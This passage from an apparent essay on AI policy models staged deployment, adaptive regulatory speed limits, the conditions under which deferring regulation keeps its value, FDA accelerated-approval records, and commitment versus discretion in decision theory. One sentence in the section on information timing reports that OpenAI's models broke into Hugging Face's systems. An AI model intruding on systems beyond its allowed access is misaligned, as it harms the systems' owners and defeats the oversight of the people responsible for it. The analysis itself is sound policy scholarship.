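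The figure of 66.8 assumes that a pilot with a tenth of the users is certain to expose the harm. If the pilot exposes a harmful system with probability *r*, and the developer goes ahead whenever it sees nothing wrong, the pilot is worth 18.2 + 48.6*r*. This exceeds the 20 from releasing to everyone at once as long as *r* is above about 4 percent, so even a rather insensitive pilot is better. Under Gans's assumption, however, a release to a tenth of users has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing harm, and the pilot is worth only about 23. The best first step would then be to release to about half of the users, which is worth about 32.5. Small pilots work well for faults that many users run into, but they are likely to miss faults that appear only in rare circumstances or after years of use.

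The calculation also assumes that a tenth of the release does a tenth of the harm. This is reasonable for bad medical advice, but not for a model that could help one malicious user do enormous damage. If the full loss of 300 can occur during the pilot, the pilot is worth only 12.8, less than either releasing to everyone or waiting without learning anything, because the developer takes nearly the whole risk for a tenth of the benefit. A developer can choose the first users carefully to reduce this risk, as OpenAI did for Astra's most advanced cyber functions. But trusted testers may not behave as a malicious user would, so the developer may also learn less.

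### Firms that deploy, pilot or wait

Companies that buy AI face a version of the same choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system across its business, run a pilot, or wait for next year's better models. The model covers the firm's profit but not harm to anyone else, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI. The pilot also has a different purpose, which is to teach the firm how to prepare data, redesign its work and check results. These lessons will make any later system more profitable, but they don't reveal whether AI is safe.

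A firm that installs a system now pays a cost it can't recover and starts earning immediately. When better models arrive, it gets only part of the benefit, because changing models means rebuilding some of the system. A firm that waits or runs a pilot earns nothing for now, and next year it installs a system only if that looks profitable.

The pilot is better than waiting if it costs no more than the profit its lessons are expected to add to next year's decision, discounted to today. It is better than both alternatives if its value after that cost also exceeds the value of installing a system now. Installing now is best if the system will capture at least this share of future improvement:

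minimum share = (value of the better of piloting and waiting − value of installing a system that never improves) / value of capturing all of the expected improvement

Tewari illustrates this with invented figures, in units where today's AI has an ability of 1:

| Expected ability next period | Share of improvement captured | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
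| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

With these figures, the minimum share is about 66 percent if the firm expects slow progress, 48 percent if it expects moderate progress, and 73 percent if it expects fast progress. Moderate progress makes installing now more attractive, because the installed system will benefit from it. Fast progress makes piloting more attractive, because the firm can use what it has learned on a much better model. Tewari notes that this pattern comes from the chosen numbers and is not a general result.

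As with the investment threshold, greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. It also makes piloting more valuable and doesn't change the value of installing now, as long as expected progress stays the same. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot, because waiting is cheaper if the pilot only teaches the firm how to use a model that will soon be obsolete.

Tewari advises firms to decide what result would turn a pilot into full deployment and what result would end it. Otherwise the pilot may become "a recurring cost center". This commercial reason for a gate applies even if the technology is perfectly safe.

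### A cap that moves with the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that a single decision-maker chooses the pace and bears the results. In practice, a developer sets the pace, knows more about its system than the government does, and bears only part of any harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines what rule a regulator should set for such a developer, allowing for both kinds of learning.

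In the model, information grows with the scale of the technology and with time, and the two can interact. Some side effects become visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so neither a brief mass release nor a long small trial would reveal them. Scale can only go up, because the firm can't take back what it has built or released.

The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what the firm wants. The regulator knows only that the firm is at least as well informed and more willing to take risks, either because other people bear some of the harm or because the firm keeps an unusually large share of the gains.

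Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it were in charge, given what it has learned so far. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without penalty, but the penalty for exceeding it is unlimited. In the base example, if harm can be discovered only through use, and discovering it takes at least a tenth of users, the cap would start at a tenth. The regulator would then remove the cap if the system proved safe and leave it in place if not.

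Their Theorem 1 states that no other rule has a better worst case. To compare two rules, the regulator imagines, for each one, the firm that would make it turn out worst for society, whatever that firm might know or want. The proof has two parts:

- The firm might know exactly what the regulator knows. No rule can then do better for society than the regulator would do if it chose the scale itself.
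- The cap never does worse than that. If the firm goes up to the cap, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops earlier, it has probably learned something worrying. Since it likes risk more than society does, news that stops the firm would have stopped society too, so stopping early is an improvement.

Under this guarantee, even a firm with good private evidence that its system is safe must stop at the cap, which delays the benefits to society. The regulator can't tell this firm from one that has become only slightly more confident and is willing to gamble.

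Koh and Sanguanmoo analysed the second kind of firm in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which has a similar cap but includes only learning by doing. They call the firm's state of mind "weak optimism". Each step without a disaster reassures the firm just enough to take the next one, although society would prefer it to stop. Without a hard limit, this kind of learning can leave society worse off than no learning at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their cap to drug trials, in which a company may test a drug on more people only after results from a smaller group.

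Theorem 2 in the 2026 paper concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. Many rules share the best worst case, but only the speed limit is also time-consistent, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Time-consistent here means that the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

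The speed limit needs no commitment because the regulator sets each cap at the level it thinks best at the time and never makes a promise it will later want to break. If the firm stops short of the cap, the regulator infers that even a risk-loving firm is worried and has no reason to offer easier terms, so the firm gains nothing by stalling. If the firm reaches the cap and asks to go further, it may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator has no reason to raise the cap without new evidence of its own.

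The other rules with the same guarantee also have a cap, but at some point they reward the firm for going all the way up to it. The regulator would then rather cancel the reward, because without it a firm with bad news would stop. These rules work as designed only if the regulator can commit to keeping the reward.

The result partly supports governments that want to delay regulation, because a regulator in this model loses nothing by waiting until next year to set next year's cap. But it needs a cap this year, and the firm has to believe that the regulator will enforce it. If a legislature passes no rule until it understands the technology, the firm chooses its own pace in the meantime.

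Koh and Sanguanmoo give no figures for the cap, which could be high, and they leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They also show that their results still hold if researchers can use the extra time to make a dangerous technology safe, a possibility that gives the regulator a second reason to go slowly.

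The results depend heavily on enforcement. The unlimited penalty means the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and stop it from going further. A regulator that finds out about a large training run only afterwards, or that has no authority over a developer abroad, can't impose such a cap.

They also depend on what the regulator can infer when a firm stops short. If the regulator knows of a danger that the firm has missed, or if the firm is more cautious than society, stopping short is no longer good for society. The same is true if the firm stops because it has run out of money or computing power, a case the model leaves out.

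Finally, the regulator in the model always weighs harms and benefits in the same way and changes its mind only when it learns something, so its later caps match its earlier plans. A new government with different priorities, or a regulator under pressure from the industry, might raise the cap without any new evidence, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

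## What must hold for a deferred decision to keep its value

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can leave next year's cap until next year, because the model guarantees that it will still be in charge, see the new evidence and act on it. A legislature that puts off a rule for AI has no such guarantee. Its deferral keeps its value only under five conditions:

- the option to regulate still exists later
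- relevant information arrives in time
- someone recognises what the information means
- that person has the power and means to act
- that person is willing to act

If any of these fails, the legislature might as well have decided never to regulate.

Suppose a legislature sees a 30 percent chance that a certain kind of AI system will do harm worth 100. A rule would prevent the harm, but it costs society 20 whether or not it was needed. Passing the rule now costs 20, and never passing it costs 30 on average. If the legislature were certain to act once the danger proved real, it would do best to wait, because society would bear the cost of the rule only 30 percent of the time, for an average of 6. If it would act in time with probability *q*, waiting costs 30 − 24*q* on average, which is below 20 only if *q* is above about 42 percent.

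| Chance that each condition holds, given the ones before it | Chance that all five hold | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6 |
| 90% | 59% | 15.8 |
| 80% | 33% | 22.1 |
| 70% | 17% | 26.0 |

A legislature that is 80 percent sure of each step should therefore pass the rule now. But if an early rule has only an 80 percent chance of preventing the harm, the expected loss from passing it now is 26, and waiting is better again, provided that a later rule would work. Much of the dispute about regulating AI is about whether early rules would work and whether governments will act later.

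### The case for waiting to regulate

Lawyers call the widening gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". Rinehart thinks that in a young market this gap is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise, though many lawyers treat it as a reason to hurry. When critics say society can't wait, Rinehart replies that regulators already have tools such as product recalls. Rinehart would leave speculative risks to the federal government rather than to hurried state bills, and thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

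Rinehart acknowledges that the regulator's freedom to decide later creates legal uncertainty for companies, which helps explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps. Rinehart says less about what happens after a danger is detected. A warning helps only if somebody can still do something about the danger, and Rinehart doesn't say who would give the warning or what they could do next.

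The same theory can support earlier rules. Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, also treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule. Because the possible harm is near-existential, they think policymakers should lean towards caution and revisit their decisions as evidence comes in.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case against early rules but reject the conclusion that governments can simply wait. Their argument for "radical optionality" rests on four assumptions. First, transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, may arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them. Third, a technology that powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will need some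 government oversight. Fourth, governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists to start.

The argument depends mostly on how long preparation takes. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write legal powers that are flexible but lawful. If it starts only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. It may then do too little, or panic and do too much.

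The proposal is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on preparation. They would accept a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted, since a small improvement in how such a transition goes would be worth far more than the money. This reasoning works for measures whose only real downside is the money spent, and they apply it only to those. They consider a burden on innovation a serious downside.

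They argue against a hands-off policy by pointing out that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so people who want no new rules for AI are assuming, often without saying so, that it won't become that powerful. They also object to strict precaution, because a ban on anything not yet proved safe ignores the harm that the ban itself may do. Such a ban might also leave the research to authoritarian states, or prevent the development of a system that could have averted a war or a pandemic. They object less to a version of precaution that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

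They also doubt that legislators can predict what rules a new technology will need. Congress regulated home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once.

The measures they would build now include confidential reporting to government, public disclosure, whistleblower protection, model testing, and security standards for model weights. They also suggest conditional rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. Such a rule is a commitment made in advance, so radical optionality does not defer every decision.

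### The option still has to exist

If a model's weights are secure, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability before release can hold the model back, and a government can still decide what to require. Neither decision affects what a foreign government does with weights it has already stolen. Winter and Bullock therefore count protection against theft as part of keeping the option open.

Competitors can also take away the option to restrict an ability later by building something similar. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* estimates that publicly available abilities trail the best models by a few months at most. If so, a government that waits before restricting a dangerous ability may find it already in wide use. The essay concludes that governments should use that time to strengthen society's defences, an option that lasts longer.

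A law can also close options. In June 2025, a budget bill before Congress included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Such a ban is an early decision that would be hard to reverse, though it may look like a way of waiting for better evidence. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to repeal the ban or replace the state laws with federal rules. They think Congress should override state laws only after it has settled on a federal approach.

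### Information has to arrive in time

The industrial revolution raises an objection to delaying the deployment of powerful AI in order to learn more about it. It was also a large and irreversible change, so the same argument would seem to have recommended delaying it, and most people are glad that nobody did. A good outcome doesn't prove that the gamble was wise, but a better reply is that people in the eighteenth century couldn't have made much use of the extra time. They had few ways to find out what steam power would do to wages or the air a century later, and no institution that could have acted on the answer, so delay would have brought losses without much learning. The objection is therefore strong against delaying AI for its own sake, but weaker against a delay during which researchers run tests that could change the decision.

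A government that defers rules faces a different problem, because the technology keeps advancing while the government learns. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites data showing that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a regulator took three years to set up, models would by then be able to handle tasks 35 times as long as when the work began. Institutions often misjudge such trends. Winter and Bullock write that the International Energy Agency kept predicting for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year.

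Much of the relevant information also stays inside companies. The institute is mainly concerned with AI systems that do AI research, which could speed up progress with little warning. Developers can choose whether to disclose how far they have automated this work. Neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

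A draft rule from the Biden administration would have helped by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimated the burden as roughly five companies sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

### Someone has to recognise the moment

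A sudden demonstration can be hard to miss. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball describes how Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, changed minds in Washington in the spring of 2026. Senior officials had played down catastrophic risks from AI. Within weeks, even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who disliked regulation, seemed to accept that such models need a staggered release. Ball had long feared that a moment like this would make policymakers panic and regulate too harshly.

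Slow harms may never produce a moment when a regulator should obviously step in. Bullock's essay in AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical job applicant whom an AI ranks 47th instead of 12th, and a borrower who pays 0.4 percent more for a loan. Nobody sues over either error. Repeated across millions of decisions, such errors come to seem normal and become part of the data for the next model.

Reporting and audits could partly answer this, since they can reveal patterns that no single applicant sees. But the measures in radical optionality mostly target sudden, large dangers from the most capable models, and an agency that watches for cyberattacks won't necessarily notice skewed loan prices. Courts can also repair some gradual harms late, under existing discrimination law, so acting late does less damage than it would with a stolen weapon. Courts need evidence, however, and another reader points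 out that a future regulator will have to reconstruct what an AI system did and why, which requires companies to have kept the records.

Thresholds set in advance are another way to make the moment visible. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded with 23 preparatory measures, which it chose to be worth taking even if the danger never appears. They had to meet five criteria:

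- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove small
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse

Several of the plan's measures, such as incident reporting and more intelligence work on foreign AI, are meant to gather information. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, would also draw up thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. If a system crossed a threshold, government and developers would consider moving researchers and computing power into safety work, society's defences, and wider use of existing AI.

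The institute says "consider" because it isn't asking anyone to commit to the guidelines. It sees their main value as having a plan ready for the day after a sudden jump in ability. Its thresholds could keep officials from overlooking the jump, but they don't settle what anyone would do about it. This caution is deliberate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They also note that no technology for verifying an international agreement is mature, and that by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.

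### Someone has to be able to act

A legislature that passes only 27 laws in a year may see the danger clearly and still be unable to respond. This is a problem for anyone who recommends waiting, including Winter and Bullock. They propose giving agencies limited powers in advance, because an agency can update a rule faster than Congress can pass a law.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the difficulty of updating a threshold written into law. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the figure would have required another bill, while an agency could have revised its own definition much sooner.

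Agencies need people as well as powers. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. Winter and Bullock report that the center's British counterpart receives about ten times as much funding, which they still consider far too little. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the risk that Europe will have rules without the expertise to enforce them.

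Bullock acknowledges that a government given this capacity may look for reasons to use it, and that nobody can rule out abuse. Rules also tend to stay once they exist, which is one reason Winter and Bullock oppose writing strict ones early. An agency or a reporting duty may be just as hard to remove. They reply that elected officials should oversee the agencies, and that reporting and testing give a government little power to abuse. They left broader emergency powers off their list because of the risk of abuse.

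However, refusing to build any capacity doesn't reliably keep government small. AI as Normal Technology, which opposes most extraordinary intervention, argues that governments that fail to prepare through normal lawmaking will end up taking more burdensome and less effective emergency measures. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes something like this in August 2026. The US administration had just refused to publish its long-awaited framework for frontier AI, while officials were restricting access to some models case by case. Leicht writes that they often half-reversed these improvised steps, but "something usually sticks".

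A policy of preparation may also suit industry, a concern discussed in Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock. In his essay, Bullock openly expects companies to benefit, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, they will be better off with a government that can regulate precisely. Shared interests don't make the policy wrong. The bigger worry is that a government can hold back on strict rules by doing nothing, but has to pass laws and spend money to build capacity. It can therefore say it is keeping its options open even if it never builds that capacity. By April 2026 the federal reporting rule was dead, and Congress was treating a bill for a federal testing programme as a gesture with no serious chance of passing.

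### Someone has to be willing to act

A regulator may have the option, the evidence, the experts and the legal power, and still not act. AI regulation is too new to show how often this happens, but medicine has more than thirty years of records. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. The FDA therefore defers its final decision while patients are already taking the drug, but a late or failed trial doesn't automatically end the approval.

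In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) followed all 167 cancer drug uses that the FDA granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. The FDA decides on each use of a drug separately.

| Status in August 2024 | Cancer uses | Median time from first approval |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 3.1 years |
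| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 3.8 years |
| Still on the market without a final decision | 34 (20%) | |

The FDA settles most cases, and the median withdrawal took only about nine months longer than the median confirmation. Much of the delay therefore probably came from the trials rather than from officials hesitating once they had the results. But the medians leave out the 34 open cases, some of which may take much longer. The timing of the withdrawals also suggests that willingness to withdraw approvals grew. Of the 31 withdrawals, 24 came in the last five years of the period and seven in the previous 27 years or so. A growing number of approvals explains part of this increase, but probably not all.

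Deadlines alone did not solve the problem. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had missed their trial deadlines. Among drugs the FDA approved on trials without a comparison group and later withdrew, withdrawal took five years on average and ten at most.

Even a clear negative result can leave the decision open. Sarepta Therapeutics sells two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The drugs received accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021, but their confirmatory trial found no improvement in movement. BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* reports that the company still asked for full approval, after reanalysing the trial without 23 participants whose results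 it thought the pandemic had distorted and adding records from patients already taking the drugs. The FDA agreed to review the material. Sarepta may have a point, since the disease is rare and progresses slowly, but by this stage patients were taking the drugs and the company was selling them and arguing for them, which makes a refusal harder.

Companies are also slow to produce evidence that could count against them. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) covers follow-up studies more broadly, including those for drugs outside the accelerated pathway. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts had objected that the safety data were limited. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients, but by the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled only 21. Liver damage was one of the dangers the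 study was meant to examine, and the agency had meanwhile identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug. In April 2026 it proposed withdrawing the approval.

The FDA may still have been right to approve drugs before the evidence was complete. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated what early access did for patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. From uses approved between 2012 and 2020, patients gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain, and 17 percent of the patients received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Withdrawing the failed uses sooner would have preserved nearly all of the benefit.

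An AI regulator would start from a weaker position than the FDA. The FDA knows which trial it is waiting for and can take a drug off the market, but nobody can recall published model weights.

Of the factors the FDA could control, the best predictor of a quick decision was whether the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval. If it had, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, compared with 7.3 if it had not. For successful drugs, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found median times to full approval of 2.8 and 5.6 years. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they believe in, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. Congress acted on earlier findings of this kind in December 2022, when it allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before accelerated approval, while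 the company still needs the agency's consent.

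## Why a decision-maker would bind itself

The FDA's new power over confirmatory trials lets it settle early what it used to leave for later. It isn't obvious why that should help a decision-maker that can rely on its own judgement, since such a decision-maker could wait and still do whatever a rule would have required, while remaining free to do something else.

This objection weakened the case for rules in monetary policy until 1977, according to *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988). Milton Friedman wanted the central bank to let the money supply grow at a constant rate, partly because a rule would help it withstand political pressure. But a central bank that agreed with Friedman could keep money growing at that rate without a rule, and change the rate if it had good reason to.

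### When a commitment adds nothing

Suppose that in the base example, where release is worth 100 if the system is safe and −300 if it is harmful, a test can give three results. (The tenth lost to delay is the same for every policy here, so the figures leave it out.)

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance of harm, given the result | Value of releasing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
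| Clean | 70% | 5% | 80 | Release |
| Doubtful | 20% | 35% | −40 | Hold |
| Bad | 10% | 95% | −280 | Hold |

A gate that allows release only after a clean result is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56. A developer that defers the decision sees the same result and makes the same choice, so deferral is worth 56 too.

To compare deferral with commitment in general, let *s* be the evidence that arrives, *p*(*s*) its probability, and *U*(*a*, *s*) the value of action *a* given that evidence. A conditional plan *f* fixes an action *f*(*s*) for every *s*, so its value is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *U*(*f*(*s*), *s*). A developer that defers picks the best action after seeing *s*, and that action is worth at least as much as *f*(*s*) for every *s*. Deferral is therefore worth at least as much as any plan. The two are equal in value only if the plan names a best action for every *s* that might occur.

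The proof uses the same *U* for both policies, so it assumes that the developer will want the same things later. It also assumes that the developer will have the same evidence under either policy and can find the best action without spending time, effort or money, and that nobody else will behave differently because the plan exists. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit needs no commitment largely because their regulator's aims never change.

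### When aims change under pressure

Suppose a rival is about to launch, and on the day of the decision the developer weighs possible harm half as heavily as it does today. It then values releasing after a doubtful result at 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 150 = 12.5, so it releases. By its present standards, that release is a loss of 40, and it will happen one time in five. Deferral is therefore worth only 48, while the gate is still worth 56.

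Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) studies this problem for a person who plans their spending over time. Even if nothing unexpected happens, the person will generally abandon the plan later unless they discount the future at a constant rate. A constant rate keeps the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Experiments suggest that people often don't discount this way. They may prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are distant, then switch when the small one comes close (*Dynamic Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

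Strotz saw two sensible responses, one of which is to precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. In the example, any penalty above 12.5 would stop the developer from releasing after a doubtful result.

The developer's other option is to accept that it will give in and plan for that. It could order a test that reports only "clean" or "not clean". A system that fails this test has a 55 percent chance of being harmful, and even a developer under pressure would hold it back, since 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 150 is −37.5. The cruder test brings the value back to 56. A developer that will misuse a doubtful result is better off without it, whereas in the earlier calculations more information could never hurt because the developer could ignore it.

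A similar failure can occur even when aims stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that runs electric current through the body. Each week the wearer may turn the current up by one of 1,000 steps in return for $10,000, but can never permanently turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel identical, so each step looks worth taking, but the wearer ends up in agony. Staged deployment could go wrong similarly if each stage adds a barely noticeable risk and the developer compares it only with the stage before. The developer could prevent this by committing to a limit on total risk before the first stage.

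### When somebody else bears the harm

Now suppose the developer feels no special pressure but bears only a third of any harm, so a harmful release means a loss of 100 for the developer and 200 for other people. After a doubtful result, release is worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 100 = 30 to the developer, so it goes ahead.

This developer makes the same decision as the developer under pressure, but the remedy is different. It would make the same choice today, without pressure from a rival, so its plan is consistent over time. Adopting the gate would leave it worse off by 6 on average, so it has no reason to bind itself. The people who would bear the other 200 have a reason to bind it, through a law or a liability rule.

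One way to separate the two problems is to ask whether the developer would choose the restriction for itself before any pressure arrives. If so, a voluntary commitment can work, provided that breaking it carries a significant penalty; otherwise, the commitment will probably be weak or easy to escape. Developers probably have both problems, and they may also promise restraint to reassure customers or prevent legislation.

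In late 2025, most voluntary promises to halt development were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a clear policy of doing so if safeguards proved insufficient. The best four scored 50 percent and the other eight 25 percent or less. xAI, for instance, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Companies would write such weak promises if they bore little of the harm or if they didn't yet know what conditions to set, and the scores don't show which reason applies.

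### When other people rely on the promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, answered the objection to Friedman without assuming that the government's aims change. Their best-known example is a government that wants no houses on a flood plain. If people build there, the government will prefer to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government could bind itself never to protect the houses, or if it banned building there, nobody would build.

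Deferral fails even though the government's goals never change, because by the time it decides, people have already acted on what they expected it to do. A plan made in advance can account for its effect on those expectations, while a later decision takes what people have already done as given. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

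Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. They assumed that:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is positive. Once people have formed their expectations, a government can reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than they expect. But people foresee this, so they expect inflation high enough that a further surprise is no longer worth it to the government. Unemployment ends up at its natural rate, and inflation is too high. A binding promise of stable prices would give the same unemployment without the inflation.

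A promise to withdraw an AI model if it proves harmful may fail for the same reason as the promise about the flood plain. Once hospitals and banks depend on the model, withdrawing it could do so much damage that a government would rather pay for repairs. A developer that foresees this has a reason to spread its model quickly. A gate before wide release is the equivalent of the ban on building there.

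Rivals may also need to rely on a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure its adversaries that it wouldn't overpower them if AI gave it the means. The promise is useful only if they believe it, and the United States could make it believable through costly signals, which reveal its intentions or change its incentives, or through "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the promise difficult or impossible to break.

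### When people have to prepare

Suppose a clean system also needs a monitor that takes one period to build. If the developer announces this requirement now, engineers can build the monitor while the tests run. If it waits until after the tests, release comes one period later, and the 56 falls by a tenth to about 50.

This is a reason to choose a target early, but only a limited reason to make it hard to change. A developer that directs its own engineers can set a provisional target and revise it. An outside laboratory that has to buy equipment for a particular test may want more assurance, because it loses its money if the developer drops the test. Friedman made a similar but broader argument that monetary rules give private businesses certainty, which Fischer found unpersuasive.

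### The price of commitment

So far the gate has depended on a test result that anyone can read. But the developer may also know things that outsiders can't check, such as how badly its customers need a security model this month. A rule that ignores this knowledge will sometimes be wrong, but letting the developer invoke it gives the developer an excuse to bypass the gate.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best compromise between the two for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. If an outsider could verify the person's reasons for spending, a contract could depend on those reasons and there would be no trade-off. For AI, this means better tests also make better commitments possible. A gate can depend on whether an attack on a browser runs, but hardly on a company's private sense of urgency.

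The model also applies to a company that must divide 100 engineers between launching a system and testing it for dangers. Suppose the company values a division at θ × log(launch engineers) + log(testers), where θ is the urgency of the launch. Because of the logarithms, each extra engineer on a task adds less value than the one before. Beforehand, the company knows only that θ is between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. Later it learns θ, which nobody else can verify, but by then it also gives testing less weight, multiplying log(testers) by a factor β below 1.

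By the company's earlier standards, the right number of testers is 100/(1 + θ), which is 67 in the calmest case and 40 in the most urgent. With β at 0.8, a company free to choose would assign 62 and 35 testers in those cases.

A company that wants fewer than 40 testers can't be responding to urgency alone, since 40 is right even for the most urgent case. There is no useful flexibility to protect below that number. The best minimum is in fact a little higher, because it also restrains companies that are exaggerating more moderately. In this example it equals the number of testers that suits the average urgency of the cases in which the minimum binds:

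| Later weight on testing (β) | Minimum number of testers | Cases in which the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50 | all |

Amador and colleagues prove in general that the stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. At 0.5, the commitment makes the company assign exactly 50 testers every time, so it can't use what it knows about the urgency. Even at 0.8, the company must assign 44 testers in an emergency when 40 would be best.

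A simple minimum, with free choice above it, is the best possible rule if and only if this quantity never falls as θ rises towards the point where the minimum starts to bind:

*F*(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × *f*(θ)

*F*(θ) is the chance that urgency is θ or less, and *f*(θ) is the probability density at θ. The condition fails if some level of urgency is common and slightly higher levels are much rarer. A better rule would then also forbid some choices above the minimum. When temptation is weak, nearly every distribution meets the condition.

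A company with more private information has more reason to allow itself flexibility, as long as its temptation stays the same. Suppose β is 0.8 and urgency takes one of two equally likely values. If the values are 0.9 and 1.1, the company's private information matters little, and the best rule fixes the number of testers at 50. If they are 0.5 and 1.5, the best rule lets the company choose between 67 and 40. When urgency is 0.5, the company would like 62, but the options are far enough apart that it prefers 67 to 40, so it chooses correctly without supervision.

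Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of the theory and showed that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste, even with only two possible levels of urgency. In the AI case, a company might be allowed to use fewer testers if it first gave up something valuable, which would discourage it from inventing emergencies. An escape clause that requires a sacrifice can therefore be better than a rigid rule or an exemption that requires none.

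Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to harm to other people. β then measures how much of that harm the decision-maker counts, and a planner who can only remove options should again consider a minimum. A tempted saver would voluntarily put money into an account that can't be opened early, but a company that ignores harm to others wouldn't volunteer for a limit on its own choices. Other tools are also available for harm to others, and Amador and colleagues note that governments have used both monetary incentives and quantity limits against pollution.

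### How exactly to write the condition

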